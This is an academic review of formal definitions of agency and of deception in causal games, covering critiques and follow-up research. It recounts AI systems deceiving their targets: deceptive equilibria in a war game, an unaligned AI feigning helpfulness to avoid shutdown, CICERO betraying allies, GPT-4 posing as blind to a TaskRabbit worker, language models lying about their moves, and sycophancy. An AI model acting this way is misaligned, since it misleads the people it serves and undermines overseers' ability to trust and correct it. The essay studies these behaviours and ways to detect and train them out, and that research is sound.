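Everitt, Carey and colleagues had proposed a remedy for recommender systems that shift their users' opinions. A designer would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their diagram, posts still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward. They concluded that the system had no incentive to change anyone's opinions and therefore considered the design safe.

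Kenton and colleagues pointed out that this depends on where the predictions come from. In practice, designers often train a predictor on past clicks. Suppose angry posts make users angrier, and angrier users click more. Angry posts will then get many clicks, so the predictor will score them highly and the recommender will show them. If angry posts had calmed users and reduced their clicks, the click data, the predictor and the recommender's policy would all have been different. The policy therefore adapts to how posts change people's opinions. On the causal definition, this is evidence that the system is trying to change those opinions.

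The original diagram does not show this because the influence runs between mechanisms, from how users react to posts, to how the predictor scores them, to the policy. Everitt, Carey and colleagues probably had a different kind of predictor in mind, for which their conclusion would hold. Leventov likewise noted that the influence disappears if the predictor is a fixed formula. But a diagram that fits both a safe and an unsafe system cannot show that a system is safe.

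Kenton and colleagues wrote that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis" and on six papers that had applied it. Everitt, an author of *Discovering Agents*, had co-written four of the six. *Discovering Agents* proposes trusting such an analysis only if the mechanisms of everything except decisions are independent of other mechanisms. The definition exposed an ambiguity in a safety argument that people who knew the method well had missed, which is good evidence that the definition is fruitful in Carnap's sense.

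### Who chooses the variables?

Ryan Carey, who had started the working group with Everitt, raised the most persistent objection. He commented that the definition works well once somebody has divided a system's variables into events and mechanisms, but that nothing in a physical system marks this division. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have right answers. In his view, the definition "serves to crystallise how hard it is to identify agents" more than it shows how to identify them.

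Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, but said that it arises naturally in a repeated game. An appendix to the paper gives the example of a program that repeatedly pulls one of several levers and receives a payout. The payout in the first round depends on the odds, and the program's choice in the second round depends on which lever it pulled in the first and what it received. If one leaves out the events of the first round and merges the two rounds, an arrow remains from the odds to the program's policy.

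This reply works for training runs, which repeat the same task many times, but someone still has to decide which events to include. Leventov objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event, and that others can take this into account. For example, a person who finds out halfway through a negotiation that the other side is lying can change tactics immediately.

Everitt replied to the question about reflexes that evolution in another environment would have given people other reflexes. A reflex therefore results from a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat results from its designers' decisions. This is consistent, but it makes agency very common. If an engineer had chosen the rock because it fitted the pipe, the rock and the engineer together would also be an agent. Everitt said he was interested in "proper agents", which adapt by themselves instead of inheriting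 their agency from evolution, design or training. He thought a human would be one but an ant probably wouldn't. Safety researchers need this distinction, which the 2022 definition does not supply.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines the thermometer, which determines whether its readings are correct.

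| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Each row is a reasonable description of the same events. All three models contain a designer's purpose somewhere, so it seems harmless that the answer depends on the choice of model. But the modeller had already picked out variables such as blueprints and thermometers. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a forum post from August 2024, points out that someone who wants to find agents inside a neural network starts with a vast number of low-level quantities and no ready-made list of variables.

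The post illustrates the difficulty with cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds that have opposite effects on heart disease. An experimenter can raise the total from 200 to 220 by adding 20 of either kind, so "raise cholesterol to 220" is not a well-defined experiment. The post uses a criterion from earlier work on causal models: a high-level variable is acceptable if every low-level way of setting it to a given value has the same effects. Researchers can use this criterion to test whether "the critic's advice" is a proper variable of a trained network, but they have to think of that variable first. A researcher who had co-written a paper on the question replied that this problem is one of the main reasons Pearl's framework probably won't be a good mathematical framework for agency. Another reader answered that any theory that makes claims about what would happen if things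 were different has the same problem.

So Carey's objection still holds. Most of the work of finding an agent comes before the algorithms start, when somebody chooses the causal model's variables. This does not show that the definition is wrong, since every causal model requires that choice.

### Is it an experiment, and is it about agents?

Leventov made two further objections. He disagreed with Kenton and colleagues' description of their algorithms as a way to discover agents from empirical data. He also argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it and people know about it only from the events it produces. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, because they advise modellers to include a variable, including a mechanism, only if it is clear how to measure and change it. How much the objection matters depends on the system. An engineer can retrain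 a program in a simulated world with slipperier ice, but nobody can change how millions of users react to angry posts, so for the recommender the experiment can only be a thought experiment.

Another reader asked how long the algorithms would take to run. Kenton had not considered this in detail, but thought the time would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, but to rule out an arrow between two variables, the published procedure also has to try every combination of values of all the others. With 20 variables that have two values each, there are 380 ordered pairs and 262,144 combinations for each pair. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods that require further assumptions.

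Everitt replied that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant", because the main value of the work is to clarify concepts. When a reader pointed out that the paper repeatedly refers to empirical data and real systems, he conceded that he had put this slightly too strongly. He said it is important that experiments could detect agents in principle, because this grounds people's thinking even when nobody can run the experiments. He said that running an algorithm to list all the agents in one's environment is "not possible, at least not yet".

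This is a good answer to the question about cost. The actor-critic and recommender examples support it, since Kenton and colleagues resolved both by working out what an experiment would show. But the answer also concedes most of Leventov's point about the word "empirical". The abstract of the journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, is more careful than the original. It describes the algorithm as discovering the presence of agents from data "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

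Leventov also objected to the word "agent". Most readers already have their own idea of what it means, and he thought the paper would be easier to follow with a term such as "consequentialist". He added that people think of agents as physical things, not as things together with the history of their creation, and that agency comes in degrees. A follower of Carnap could reply that a useful definition may depart from ordinary usage, but this one departs from it on an important case, since a newly released model might fail to count as an agent merely because its weights no longer change. Strawson's charge of changing the subject therefore applies to any public use of the definition, though it matters less to researchers who know how the definition treats frozen policies.

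### From the journal to the theory of world models

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2023, and a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence later reprinted the abstract. The definition also appeared in the group's 2023 tutorial and two introductory forum posts on causality and agency that June. By August 2024, 16 posts and eight comments on the forums had linked to the announcement, though some of these links may be only passing mentions.

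The most substantial theoretical work to take up the idea is *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Richens and Everitt, who also co-wrote the paper with Kenton. Citing Kenton and colleagues, they describe agents as goal-directed systems that would change their behaviour if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed. They prove that any system that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

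A simple example shows how the proof works. An agent guesses whether a hidden lamp is on, and scores 1 for a correct guess. The lamp is on with probability 0.8, but an observer watching the agent doesn't know this. Somebody announces that they will switch the lamp off with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. The lamp is then on with probability (1 − m) × 0.8. As m increases, the agent should guess "on" until this probability falls to 0.5, which happens at m = 0.375. An observer who sees the agent change its guess at that point can calculate 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8, and so learns the original probability from the agent's choices.

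Richens and Everitt extend this to whole graphs of hidden causes. For almost all decision problems that meet their conditions, the best policies under all such changes determine both the graph and its probabilities. If the agent scores slightly below the best possible, the observer recovers an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with two hidden variables, and measured how the recovered models' errors depended on the agent's performance.

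Richens and Everitt paraphrase the definition and build their theory on the paraphrase, so they adopt the idea behind it more than the definition itself. Their theorems do not use terminal arrows or either algorithm, and they require an agent to perform well after a change, whereas Kenton and colleagues require only that its policy would change. The theorems also exclude any task in which the agent's decision affects its utility by changing the environment, such as that of the mouse on ice, whose choice matters only through where it lands. Richens and Everitt expect that others can remove this restriction.

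They do repeat one formal consequence. Many methods for learning causes from data assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. For example, the law relating altitude to temperature is the same in every country. Kenton and colleagues had shown that this assumption fails whenever the data come from a system that contains agents, because an agent's policy responds to other mechanisms.

Later papers moved further from the 2022 definition. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must encode a model of its world in its network's activations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments that are random or only partly observable.

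### Agents as solvers of decision problems

Within weeks, Biehl and Virgo, researchers in Tokyo outside the group, published a rival account, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). They start from a machine whose inner workings are fully known and ask whether one can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden and each action earns a reward. A machine solves one if its supposed beliefs change according to Bayes' rule and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. They define an agent as a machine together with a problem that it solves in this way.

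For example, suppose a machine's task is to face some hidden cheese. At each step it receives a smell, which comes from the correct side three times out of four. The machine has a counter that goes up by one for a smell from the right and down by one for a smell from the left, and it faces right whenever the counter is above zero. One can interpret a count of n as the belief that the odds of the cheese being on the right are 3ⁿ to 1. This interpretation is consistent because each smell from the right multiplies the odds by three, as Bayes' rule requires, and the machine always faces the more likely side. It would fail if the counter ignored every other smell.

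Biehl and Virgo's account does not depend on how the machine came to exist. They name this as one difference from Kenton and colleagues, whose definition takes the creation process into account. A frozen policy can therefore be an agent under Biehl and Virgo's account. Its beliefs must be consistent but can be false, so a machine can be an agent while failing at everything it does. The account also requires exact Bayesian reasoning and perfect choices, which no animal or large neural network is likely to achieve. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these requirements for precision, not because they are realistic.

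They mention *Discovering Agents* only in one short paragraph and leave a detailed comparison to later work, so this counts as a citation on the scale of adoption. They continued their own approach separately. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), on attributing goals and beliefs to random processes, received support from two organisations that fund alignment research. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) drops the requirement to know the machine's internal states and interprets only its outward behaviour.

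### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalized a limitation of the 2022 definition. They argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without making certain choices, which they call a reference frame. All but one of the 16 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and one of them, Jonathan Richens, had also co-written *Discovering Agents*.

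"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" divides agency into four parts and argues that each depends on a choice. An observer must decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Whether the system is the source of its own actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, a point adapted from Kenton and colleagues' point about decisions and utilities. Whether it has a goal depends on which goals count as meaningful, since any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. This looks like a problem for Biehl and Virgo too, because every action is a best action when all rewards are equal.

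The last part is adaptation. Abel and colleagues observe that a rule for choosing actions is adaptive if any change in its output counts, since it produces different actions in different states, but not if it is considered as a single fixed rule. The same ambiguity arises for the language model with two buttons, and it suggests that whether a frozen policy adapts depends on what someone decides to count as a change.

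Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is stronger than their argument supports. They argue philosophically, without formally defining a frame or proving their claim, and they suggest that one might choose frames by how well they help predict a system, in the spirit of Dennett. If some frames predict better than others, the choice between them is not arbitrary. The number of agents in a system does depend on the level of detail, but Kenton had expected, without any results on the question, that whether the system contains any agents usually would not. Nobody seems to have settled which of them is right.

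### Has anyone run the algorithms?

Nobody appears to have published a run of Algorithms 1 and 2 on a trained AI system. Kenton and colleagues derived the graphs in their examples by reasoning about how each system would respond. The experiment by Richens and Everitt comes closest, but it used simulated decision-makers and recovered the causes in their environment. It assumed an agent was present instead of testing for one. The 2024 post on variables gives a condition that the algorithms' interventions would have to meet in a real neural network, but sets aside how to find, in practice, variables that meet it.

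There is also no sign that a developer has used the definition to decide whether to train, release or restrict a system. Its one clear effect on a safety judgement was to prompt a reassessment of the recommender, which was only a proposed design.

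## The definition of deception in structural causal games

The group's definition of deception involves a deceiver, S, a target, T, and a proposition. S deceives T about the proposition if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false, and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt published the full account in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. A shorter paper, *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023), sets out the three clauses with worked examples. Both S and T are agents in Kenton and colleagues' sense because they would adapt their policies if their actions had different effects.

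### Where the clauses come from

The clauses follow a philosophical debate that James Edwin Mahon surveys in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). A dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. This is too broad, because it includes a white object that looks red in a certain light. It also includes people who mislead by accident. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul concludes that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him, because deception has to be intentional. On the traditional definition, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to have a false belief, and knows or believes that it is false.

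Clause 3 is weaker than this, because it only requires that S lack the belief. Ward and his co-authors follow the philosopher Thomas Carson here. In one example behind Carson's definition, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Carson would say that Michael deceived Gertrude, even though Michael never thought the bridge was dangerous. Mahon is not sure that such cases require changing the traditional definition.

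Deceiving, unlike lying, does not require a statement. People can deceive by dressing up as a police officer, or by packing a bag in front of a thief as if going on holiday. This suits causal games, in which S's decision can be any action.

### Tests for belief and intention

Whether software has beliefs and intentions is controversial, so Ward and colleagues define both by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if

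- it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and
- it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

The test adds to the graph an arrow that gives the agent this information, then compares the agent's decisions with and without the arrow. Philosophers would call the result acceptance rather than belief, because it requires only that the agent act as if it were certain.

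Under the test for intention, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if some other policy would be at least as good for the agent were the outcome certain to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He would still light the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect.

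### The war game

S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and knows which it is. S then defends or retreats. T sees what S does, but not how strong S is, and decides whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or for leaving a strong S alone, and 0 otherwise. S gains 2 if T does not attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

| S's strength and action | S's payoff if T attacks | S's payoff if T does not attack |
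|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 1 | 3 |
| Strong, retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, defends | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, retreats | 1 | 3 |

Suppose S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. This is a Nash equilibrium. A weak S gets 2 by defending but would get 1 by retreating, because T would then attack. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so T learns nothing from seeing it defend, and the probability that S is strong is still 0.9. T therefore scores 0.9 on average by not attacking, and would score 0.1 by attacking.

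Now suppose that S is in fact weak, and take the proposition "S is strong".

S's policy meets clause 1 because S defends when weak in order to stop T from attacking, and so intentionally causes T's decision. This policy is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 to S on average. The honest policy, defending when strong and retreating when weak, is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because T attacks whenever S retreats. If T were never going to attack, the honest policy would be worth 3, and S would prefer it.

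**Clause 2.** T does not attack. It would have done the same if it had observed that S is strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that S is weak. T therefore believes that S is strong, which is false.

**Clause 3** is met because S does not believe that it is strong. S has observed that it is weak, yet it defends, as it would if it were strong, so its behaviour does not depend on the proposition.

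All three clauses hold, so S deceives T. S gains only 0.1 on average from the deception, and T loses the same amount, since T would score 1 every time if S were honest.

### Acting as if something were true

By the same test, the weak S does not believe that it is weak either, even though it has observed that it is, because it would also defend if it were strong. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) works through the same game and says at this step that S does not believe it is weak, where it should say "strong". This is presumably a slip, and it makes no difference because S believes neither.

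The test causes more trouble when a speaker is sincere but would have said the same thing anyway. Suppose a sales program's records wrongly show that a heater is safe, and the program recommends the heater to everyone, as it would whatever the records showed. A customer buys it, falsely believing it is safe. Since the program's behaviour does not depend on the heater's safety, the program does not believe the heater is safe under this test, and all three clauses hold if it recommends the heater to get the sale. That seems right for a seller who never cared whether the heater was safe, which is Michael's attitude to the bridge, but wrong for one who checked carefully and made a mistake. The test treats the two sellers alike if both would have recommended the heater regardless.

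The 2023 test can also attribute odd beliefs to T. An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), describes a game in which an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's preferences. The AI chooses whether to help the human, who then decides whether to shut it down. In equilibrium, the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down. An unaligned AI scores 9 by helping and would score −9 by not helping. The human acts as though the AI were aligned, and would have shut it down if they had observed that it was unaligned. By the 2023 test, the human therefore believes that the AI is aligned, although the evidence still leaves the probability at one half.

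An agent's beliefs in this sense also depend on the stakes. Suppose that in the war game S always defends, but attacking a weak S is worth 10 to T instead of 1. Attacking then earns T 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, against 0.9 for not attacking. T therefore attacks, and so counts as believing that S is weak, even though the chance of this is only one in ten. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a graded notion of belief might measure deception more precisely, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

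### Earlier accounts of intention

The intention test extends one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They started from a simpler test, in which people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action been unable to affect it. This test fails when someone has two sufficient reasons to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb that will kill his cousin Rufus and Rufus's lunch companion Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If the bomb could not affect whether Rufus dies, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so by the simpler test he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for a smallest set of outcomes such that Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if it could not affect any of them. This set contains both deaths, so he intends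 both.

The result also depends on which alternatives the agent's action is compared with. Suppose a philanthropist, Daniel, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or another that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs him 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If the five schools were certain to get support anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch. Compared with the second programme, then, he intends only to support the schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both the schools and the clinics. If only the schools were certain to get support, doing nothing would be worth 5 and he would still fund the first programme, but if the four clinics were certain to get it too, doing nothing would be worth 9 and he would choose that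 instead.

In the war game, too, S's intention depends on which alternative its policy is compared with. S intends to prevent an attack if the alternative is the honest policy, but not if the only alternative is always to retreat. Even if T were certain not to attack, always retreating would be worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, which is less than the 2.9 S gets from defending. S would therefore keep defending, and so would not intentionally cause T's decision. Whoever applies the definition has to decide which alternatives are relevant, and honesty is the natural choice in a test for deception.

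The choice of variables affects what counts as intended, just as it affects what counts as an agent. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits and kills one man and stops. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the person intends the death. The same problem could arise with a deceiver who wants a sale and regards the buyer's false belief as a mere side effect. Clause 1 avoids it by requiring S to intend T's decision instead of T's belief.

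Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends the best outcome of any variable it intends to affect. The short 2023 paper on deception adopts this rule, but Ward and colleagues rejected it a year later. In their example, a recommender system gets a reward when its user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the system but one it cannot influence. Under the old rule, the system intends the user to "watch" only in this case, and does not intend the user to watch an addictive video, even though it showed the video for that reason. The 2024 definition applies the test to particular outcomes in particular circumstances, and an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can affect.

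The 2024 paper also gives a version of its definition of intention that does not require knowing the agent's utility function. An observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The paper applies this to an agent that other researchers had trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. With the coin placed directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

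The test gave a less clear result with GPT-4. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or the extra sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless, in which case perhaps it did have that intention. Adding a sentence to a prompt can therefore change more than the one outcome the observer wants to hold fixed.

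### What the definition excludes

The definition excludes two kinds of unintended misleading. In one example from the short 2023 paper, a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and misleads the other submarine. The sender wanted to influence the receiver's decision but did not intend the mistake. In the other example, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate wrongly calls the ball in. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, but clause 3 fails because the umpire believes the call is correct.

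The 2023 definition also excludes deception that is only a side effect. This is a change from Ward and colleagues' 2022 paper, which defined an incentive to deceive without mentioning belief or intention. In one of that paper's examples, an AI system that guards a diamond gets rewards for accurate predictions. It reports the diamond's location in coordinates so precise that its human operator can't understand them and has to guess whether the diamond is still there. This meets the 2022 definition but not the 2023 one, because the operator's decision doesn't affect the system's reward, and the system would still give the coordinates if that decision were already fixed.

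Whether the 2023 definition is an improvement depends on what it is used for. It is closer to ordinary usage, but the operator is no better informed. Ward and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that a broad definition suits safety-critical uses, because a guarantee against deception then covers more cases.

Criminal law does not always excuse harmful side effects. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want the passengers to die, but knows they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in some cases it is enough for murder. Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm as a foreseen side effect more often than as a goal. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), warns that a narrow definition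 of intent can allow unacceptable outcomes to be classed as unintended side effects, and adds oblique intent to accounts such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

The English civil wrong of deceit requires the speaker to intend the victim to act on a false statement, much as the 2023 definition requires S to intend T's decision. The victim must also suffer a loss, which the 2023 definition does not require. Ashton cites a reading of the law under which oblique intent is enough, so a speaker is liable if they know that the victim will almost certainly act on the statement.

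If S says something true and believes it, S does not deceive anyone about that statement, because clause 2 requires a falsehood. But S may use the statement to deceive someone about something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill for the past two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, and acts on this as she intended, she has deceived him about that, though not about Valentino's health. A test that checks only what a system says would miss this, so the tester has to identify the unstated proposition that the listener is led to believe.

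Philosophers often distinguish withholding information from deceiving, so the definition might also seem to exclude withholding. In another example from the 2022 paper, an AI system that wants to prevent a nuclear launch can hide an intelligence report that it has not read. The report reveals whether an attack is coming. Suppose the probability of an attack is 0.4. Without the report, the human commander does not launch. Ward and colleagues expected a definition based on honesty to exclude this case, because the system doesn't know what it is hiding.

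The 2023 clauses appear to count this case as deception. Suppose an attack is coming, and consider the proposition "no attack is coming". Clause 1 holds because the system hides the report to prevent a launch, and revealing it would have served the system equally well if a launch were already ruled out. Clause 2 holds because the commander acts as though the proposition were true, and would have launched after observing that it was false. Clause 3 holds because the system would also have hidden the report if it had known of the attack, so it does not believe the proposition. The case qualifies because the belief test does not distinguish a commander who is convinced that no attack is coming from one who is only acting on the probabilities.

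### Training agents not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that checks whether a policy is deceptive, and used it in training. They compared two methods on the war game and on a betting game. In the betting game, S sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and sends T a report, and T then bets on the number. S normally gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten S gains more if T bets on the next number up (or on 0, if the number is 2). S can report honestly every time, or give a false report on these occasions. T should follow the reports even if S gives these false ones, because the reports would still be right nine times out of ten, while a guess would be right one time in three.

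One method, called path-specific objectives, removes the link from S's decision to T's decision during training. In the war game, this leaves S with only the payoff for the action that suits its strength, so it learns to be honest. In the betting game, S can gain only through T's bet, so without the link all its policies are equally good and it learns nothing. The method prevents deception by stopping S from learning to influence T at all, so S also can't learn to teach, persuade or coordinate with T.

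The other method, shielding, starts with a policy known to be safe. Whenever training produces a better policy, the program checks it against the three clauses in every possible situation, and S adopts it only if it is not deceptive.

| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest score | Deceptive, highest score |
| Path-specific objectives | Honest, best honest score | Not deceptive, learns nothing |
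| Shielding | Honest, best honest score | Honest, best honest score |

The shield rejects exactly those policies that meet the definition, so the shielded agents were, as expected, not deceptive. The results therefore do not test whether the definition is a good one, but they show that a program can apply it and that an agent in the betting game can stay honest without giving up all its influence.

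Sahbane and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Both games last a single round, and anyone can work out the best policies by hand. They also kept T's policy fixed, so T never learned to distrust S. Shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody knows whether shielding reliably leads to good policies. Checking every situation is easy in the betting game, which has six, but a game with 20 two-valued chance variables has more than a million. For larger problems, Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of situations, which could miss a policy that deceives only rarely.

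## What later deception research took from the formal definition

Most researchers who cite Ward and colleagues' definition of deception cite only the one-sentence version: to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They rarely mention the causal games that make this definition precise, and several then use a definition that does not require intention.

### Praise from critics of scheming research

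The most favourable mention of the formal definition comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which many people took as evidence that apes could combine words. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs that kept repeating a request for an orange.

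Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming makes similar mistakes: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in mental terms that the experiments don't support. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be a blind person to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

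To avoid unwarranted mental terms, they advise researchers to speak of deception only when a system misleads someone while privately representing the truth accurately. They single out the formal definition here for its care, but their condition is stricter than clause 3, which requires only that the deceiver not share the target's belief. Elsewhere they cite the same paper for the looser idea that deception is an attempt to mislead with untrue information, although a deceiver in the formal sense need not say anything. They use the definition as an example of careful wording but don't apply its three clauses to any of the experiments they criticise.

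### Citing the definition but dropping intention

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, cite the formal definition and a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues. They take from both a working notion of deception as a misrepresentation of the truth that can influence the recipient's behaviour, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The first clause of the formal definition requires intention, but they chose a notion that does not mention it because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

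For more detail, some later deception research turns to work on animals, which faces the same problem. On the functional account used there, a signal is deceptive if the receiver takes it to mean X and acts accordingly, the sender benefits, and X is false.

Taylor and Bergen tested 18 language models on games in which each of two players chooses A or B. In one game, the model earns 20 points and its opponent nothing if both choose A, so the opponent would rather choose differently from the model. The model chooses first and sends a message before the opponent chooses. A model that has picked A can gain by writing that it picked B, because an opponent who believes this will pick A. Nobody told the models to deceive, but all of them misrepresented their choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more often when it could benefit them.

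In one control condition, the opponent chose before the message arrived, so a lie could not affect the choice. This is close to the simple test of intention that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner started from, in which the action cannot affect the outcome. Taylor and Bergen left intention out of their definition but included something like a test for it in their experiment.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) summarise the formal definition fairly accurately in *The Secret Agenda*, but set it aside because some such definitions may treat machines too much like people. They follow Park and colleagues in looking only at behaviour. They gave 38 models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know its allegiance. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and every model lied at least once.

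Their own initial definition still includes "knowingly false information", which depends on what the model knows. This is a minor problem here because the model's allegiance is written in the transcript. It would be a bigger problem if the model could learn the truth only from its training, because the researchers would then have to find out what it knew.

### Two definitions that replaced it

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They look for regular behaviour that tends to create false beliefs in users and that arises because the system is optimising for something other than truth, whether or not it literally has beliefs or goals.

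Park and colleagues give widely varying examples of deception. Meta's program CICERO, playing France in the board game Diplomacy, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to help England defend it. Park and colleagues also include sycophancy, in which chatbots agree with whoever they are talking to, and the repetition of common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

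They justify this breadth by asking whether people would treat the same behaviour as deceptive in a human being. CICERO passes this test, but the misconceptions mostly do not. We would call a person who repeats the common misconception about knuckles mistaken, not deceptive. One experiment in the survey found that language models gave worse answers to people who seemed less educated, and we might judge a person who did that more harshly.

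Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) adapts both earlier definitions. It defines strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. The attempt need not succeed, whereas the formal definition requires the target to hold a false belief. Strategic deception also comes in degrees, and Apollo's definition excludes pathological liars whose lies serve no consistent purpose.

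Apollo Research explains in an appendix that it dropped the condition that the deceiver does not believe the falsehood, partly because a deceiver may think something is probably false without being certain. This is a reasonable objection to the traditional definition, but not to clause 3, because someone who thinks a statement is probably false doesn't believe it.

Apollo Research also replaced "intentionally" with "in order to accomplish some outcome", which it considers nearly identical in theory but "much clearer to determine in practice". The new wording still requires intention, since acting in order to bring something about means aiming at it, but it drops the formal definition's test for whether the agent has that aim.

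### A signaller and a receiver

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a long survey led from Peking University, develop the functional account from animal research. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if

- the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain,
- the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, and
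- the belief differs from what the signaller believes, even if it happens to be true.

Chen and colleagues say this avoids attributing intentions to the system. But the third condition attributes beliefs to the system, so anyone applying the definition still has to work out what it believes. Their summary of the survey instead describes the receiver's beliefs as departing from reality, which is a different condition.

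They also want to distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model makes something up because it lacks the information. They propose three signs of deception: the false signal becomes more likely as its benefit rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. The first sign serves much the same purpose as intention, because it can be used to test whether the benefit explains the behaviour.

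### Scores for intention and behaviour

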